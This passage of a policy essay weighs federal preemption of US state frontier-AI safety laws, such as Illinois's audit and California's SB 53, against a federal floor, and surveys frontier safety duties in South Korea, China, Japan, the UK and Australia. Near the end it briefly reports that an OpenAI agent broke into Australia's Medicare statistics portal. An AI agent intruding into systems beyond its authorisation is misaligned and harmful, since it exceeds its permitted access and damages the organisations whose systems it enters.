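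Somebody would still have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". Illinois's audit would cover some companies that the July version of the federal audit would miss, but its auditors would have no explicit right to question staff or examine systems. A judge comparing the two audits as a whole could reasonably decide either way. It would be simpler to preserve every state duty that a company can meet without breaking the federal law.

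| Measure | What it would do to state law | Duration | Effect on Illinois's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Block most laws restricting AI | Ten years, later five | Would have blocked it |
| December 2025 order | Nothing directly; federal lawyers challenge laws in court | No end date | None unless a court strikes it down |
| Great American AI Act draft | Block laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Probably blocked during the freeze |
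| FRONTIER Act, July text | Block new duties in three areas | Permanent | Blocked, if courts follow the sponsors' intent |
| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Displace only less protective laws | For the bill text to settle | Survives if it counts as more protective |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Set a minimum that states may exceed | For the bill text to settle | Survives if it goes beyond the federal rules |

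### The case for one national rulebook

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say developers need one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasts uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork".

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, but these covered AI of every kind, so neither figure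 is much help in assessing frontier safety laws.

Those laws apply to a handful of companies and are nearly identical, so complying with three of them should cost little more than complying with one. Costs could rise if more states wrote their own versions. If ten states each required a separate $5 million audit, the $50 million total would be 10 percent of a company's annual revenue if it took in $500 million a year, but 0.1 percent if it took in $50 billion. Duplicate audits would also take up the time of the few people qualified to do them.

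States can also avoid duplication without a federal ceiling. California, New York and Illinois already let developers comply by following an equivalent federal regime, and states could also accept one another's audits.

Supporters of preemption also say that state rules could slow American developers and help Chinese competitors. This would be a serious concern if states made companies wait for permission to release models. None of the three frontier laws requires this, so the argument is much stronger against possible future laws than against these.

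A better argument for federal law is that states lack the capacity to regulate frontier developers. Bullock notes that Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. California cannot make xAI replace what he calls a "barebones" safety framework with a more informative one. The Commerce Department has decades of experience with complex rules, and Bullock thinks the federal government should start building AI expertise before an emergency.

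This is a convincing case for a federal law, but it does not require a ceiling, because the Commerce Department could learn to regulate frontier models while state laws remained in force. The ceiling has more to do with winning votes. Bullock describes the June draft as a trade in which Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, accepted new federal duties, and Trahan accepted preemption to get them. Bullock would support preempting only the state rules that Congress replaced, but he judged the June draft harmful overall because it preempted so much more.

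### The case for letting states go further

Under a ceiling, the public depends on a federal office that does not exist yet. If its head were slow, underfunded or hostile to the law, states could not compensate. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. A floor gives some protection against a weak regulator but creates some duplication.

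States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them. Bullock finds that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word, and the FRONTIER Act later included a compliance audit much like Illinois's. But Illinois's audits start in 2028, so a federal ceiling enacted in 2027 would end the requirement before anyone knew whether it worked.

Critics of the June draft also worried about losing protections unrelated to catastrophe. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws. Section 9 addresses much of this by expressly preserving state authority over minors and the use of AI systems, though the uncertainty about small developers remains.

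### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). The article predicts that state laws will continue to differ, but that the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A broad federal limit on how strict state laws can be now looks unlikely, since the leading House bill is already moving towards a minimum standard that states could exceed.

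Republicans will still have some power to demand preemption. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats may therefore have to choose between a federal law with some preemption and no federal law. Without a federal law, the state laws stay in force and states can keep adding to them, so developers have to prepare for the Illinois audit.

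### Safety duties outside the United States

The EU already has binding safety duties for the most capable models. Other governments have mostly relied on cooperation, and where they have passed laws, the duties are often weak.

| Country | Safety duties for frontier developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks, monitor for incidents, report to the government | Binding since January 2026 |
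| China | Security assessment and filing for public generative AI services; wider AI legislation announced | Existing rules binding; wider law planned |
| Japan | Cooperate with government policy | No penalties; voluntary in practice |
| United Kingdom | Give the AI Security Institute access for testing | Voluntary; government promised legislation in 2024 |
| Australia | No dedicated frontier duties | Tougher rules planned after the Medicare breach |

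South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. But the rules add further conditions to the compute threshold, and the government said when the law took effect that no model yet met them all. Even if a model did, the maximum fine of about $20,000 would do little to deter a frontier developer.

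China's existing rules are binding, but its filing system mainly covers the content that public AI services produce. The government included a general AI law in its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover experiments and internal use, which a filing requirement for public services does not. But companies can't plan for specific duties until the government publishes a text.

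Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 has no penalties. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance. This may work for companies that value good relations with the government, but it gives officials little leverage over a foreign developer that ignores their advice.

Before it won the 2024 election, the UK's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the plan in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out its programme for Parliament, but published no bill in the following year and a half. The AI Security Institute still tests models only when developers agree, so British officials have gained technical expertise but lack the legal power to act on what they find.

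Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including general-purpose models, in September 2024. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 set them aside and relied instead on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. Six months later, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was planning a crackdown in response. An Australian law modelled on SB 53 would probably not have covered that breach. Australia would gain more from requiring any developer that sells AI services in the country to promptly tell Australian organizations when one of its models has broken into their systems.
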